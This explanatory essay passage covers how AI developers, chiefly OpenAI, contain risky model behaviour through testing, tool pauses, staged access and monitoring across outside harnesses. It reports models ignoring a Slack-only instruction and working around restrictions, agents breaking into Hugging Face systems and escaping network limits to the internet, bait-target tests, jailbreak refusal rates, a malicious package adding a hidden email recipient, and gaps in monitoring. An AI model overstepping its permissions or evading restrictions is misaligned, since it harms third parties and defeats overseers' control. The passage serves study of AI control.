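Tests also miss behaviour that appears only when a model has more time. OpenAI told its long-running model to post some results only to Slack. The model found other instructions that asked for a submission on GitHub, followed those, and spent an hour finding a way around the restrictions that blocked it, whereas earlier models had given up. OpenAI concluded that it cannot anticipate every behaviour with a fixed set of tests, so it combines testing with limited release, monitoring and the ability to pause.

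Developers can use what they learn from an incident in later tests. After OpenAI agents taking a cyber evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI built a simulation with bait targets outside the assigned task. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, tried to reach the targets in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. This is encouraging evidence about one kind of failure, but it doesn't cover other tasks or tools.

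### Withholding tools as a safety measure

If a tool makes a model dangerous, removing the tool may be the quickest response. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused research-cluster work in which frontier models could run code or use tools with internet access. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI later restored a more limited way to run code and assessed individual workloads before letting them resume. In August 2026, it also paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

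A larger pause followed in September, after an agent in a training run got past OpenAI's network restrictions on the 20th and reached the public internet. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* quotes OpenAI's decision to pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had tested the system further. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* called it the second pause in development in three months.

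The broad definition makes sense because many tools can reach the internet. A ban on browsers alone would not cover a code interpreter that can download files. But a broad pause also stops useful work, including evaluations of how the model behaves with tools. OpenAI therefore needs a secure environment for testing the model before it can safely end the pause.

OpenAI also decided not to resume training the model involved in the incident, even though the training had correctly penalised its behaviour. Taking away tools limits what a model can reach but doesn't remove a tendency that training has put into the weights.

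For Astra's release, OpenAI restricted functions rather than tools. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that only a small group of testers would get the most advanced cyber features. OpenAI planned to extend access later through Daybreak Blue. Other customers can use Astra for different work, but training and additional filters make it refuse requests for advanced attacks.

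In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around these restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. If each attempt against Astra independently had an 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI also monitors accounts and applies stricter limits to those it considers risky. Refusals are therefore more useful when the company can link repeated attempts by the same person.

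OpenAI has a reason not to withhold these functions from everyone. In *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), it argues that trusted defenders need advanced AI before attackers deploy it on a large scale, so that defenders can find and fix flaws first. Delaying a tool to keep it from attackers can also leave defenders with more undiscovered flaws.

### When another company runs the harness

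Some of these controls stop working when an outside company supplies the tools:

| Arrangement | Who can remove a tool | What the core's developer can monitor |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own product | The developer | The model's activity and the harness |
| An outside harness that uses the developer's API | The harness's maker or its user | The model's activity, its calls and any results sent back |
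| Published weights on someone else's computer | Whoever runs the model | Nothing, unless the operator shares it |

OpenAI can remove a browser from ChatGPT for every user, but it can't remove the browser or command line from OpenCode. It can still stop its model from calling those tools, because the model runs on computers that OpenAI controls. Astra's monitors check the model's reasoning and actions in both cases. According to OpenAI, a user in ChatGPT or Codex may be able to review a paused action and continue, while a task that uses the API stops.

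Neither OpenAI nor the harness's maker has a full record, so investigating a failure would require records from both. OpenAI can examine the model's reasoning and the text sent to and from it, but not everything a tool does. For example, it could not have seen the hidden recipient that the fake Postmark package added after the model wrote an email. The harness's maker can check what its own tools did, but it may not have access to the model's private reasoning.

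A harness can also divide one job among models from several companies, so each company sees only part of it. OpenAI's safeguards have become better at connecting separate conversations, but they can't track the parts of a job that run on a competitor's model. Even within OpenAI, internal monitoring misses some agent activity, mainly from custom or local deployments, according to AINews.

Axios reports that Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks can build OpenAI's cyber models into their security products and services. OpenAI can approve these companies directly, but then depends partly on them to check their own customers. Restrictions on the core model can still apply in an outside harness, but restrictions on tools need the cooperation of whoever runs that harness.

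### Control in one company or many

A closed core lets one company stop a dangerous function everywhere at once, but it also gives that company a great deal of power. Branwen quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warning that even an AI that only answered questions, and worked exactly as intended, could give its operator a decisive advantage over everyone else. Bostrom was writing about systems far more capable than today's, but staged access to Astra raises the same concern on a smaller scale, because OpenAI decides who counts as a trusted defender and who has to wait.

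Opening the tools does little to spread this power, because toolmakers still depend on the core model. Customers are better protected if there are several capable core models, or if they can run one themselves from published weights.

Using several suppliers reduces some risks and increases others. Suppose each supplier has a 5% chance of a serious failure in a year. If everyone uses the same one, there is a 5% chance that everyone is affected at once. With ten independent suppliers, a similar share of customers would be affected on average, but all ten suppliers would be extremely unlikely to fail at once.

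Having more suppliers, however, raises the risk of misuse. If each of the ten suppliers independently has a 5% chance of leaving a dangerous function unprotected, there is about a 40% chance that at least one does, and an attacker needs only one. A supplier that offers access through an API can add the protection later, but a developer that has published its model's weights can't recall the copies.

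Spreading control therefore makes more sense for ordinary work, where the main dangers are price rises, outages and errors. The case for limiting access is strongest for the few functions that could help someone cause very serious harm, though OpenAI expects its safeguards to sometimes interrupt legitimate security work. Drexler's proposal faces the same tradeoff, since he wanted competing services that could check one another but warned that powerful services could help malicious users.

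A developer can leave its tools open while restricting the core model's most dangerous functions, but outsiders then have to trust the developer's judgement about what those functions can do. Independent testers could check that judgement if they had the same access as the selected defenders and could attach their own tools. If they had only the public version, they would mostly measure how often the model refuses.
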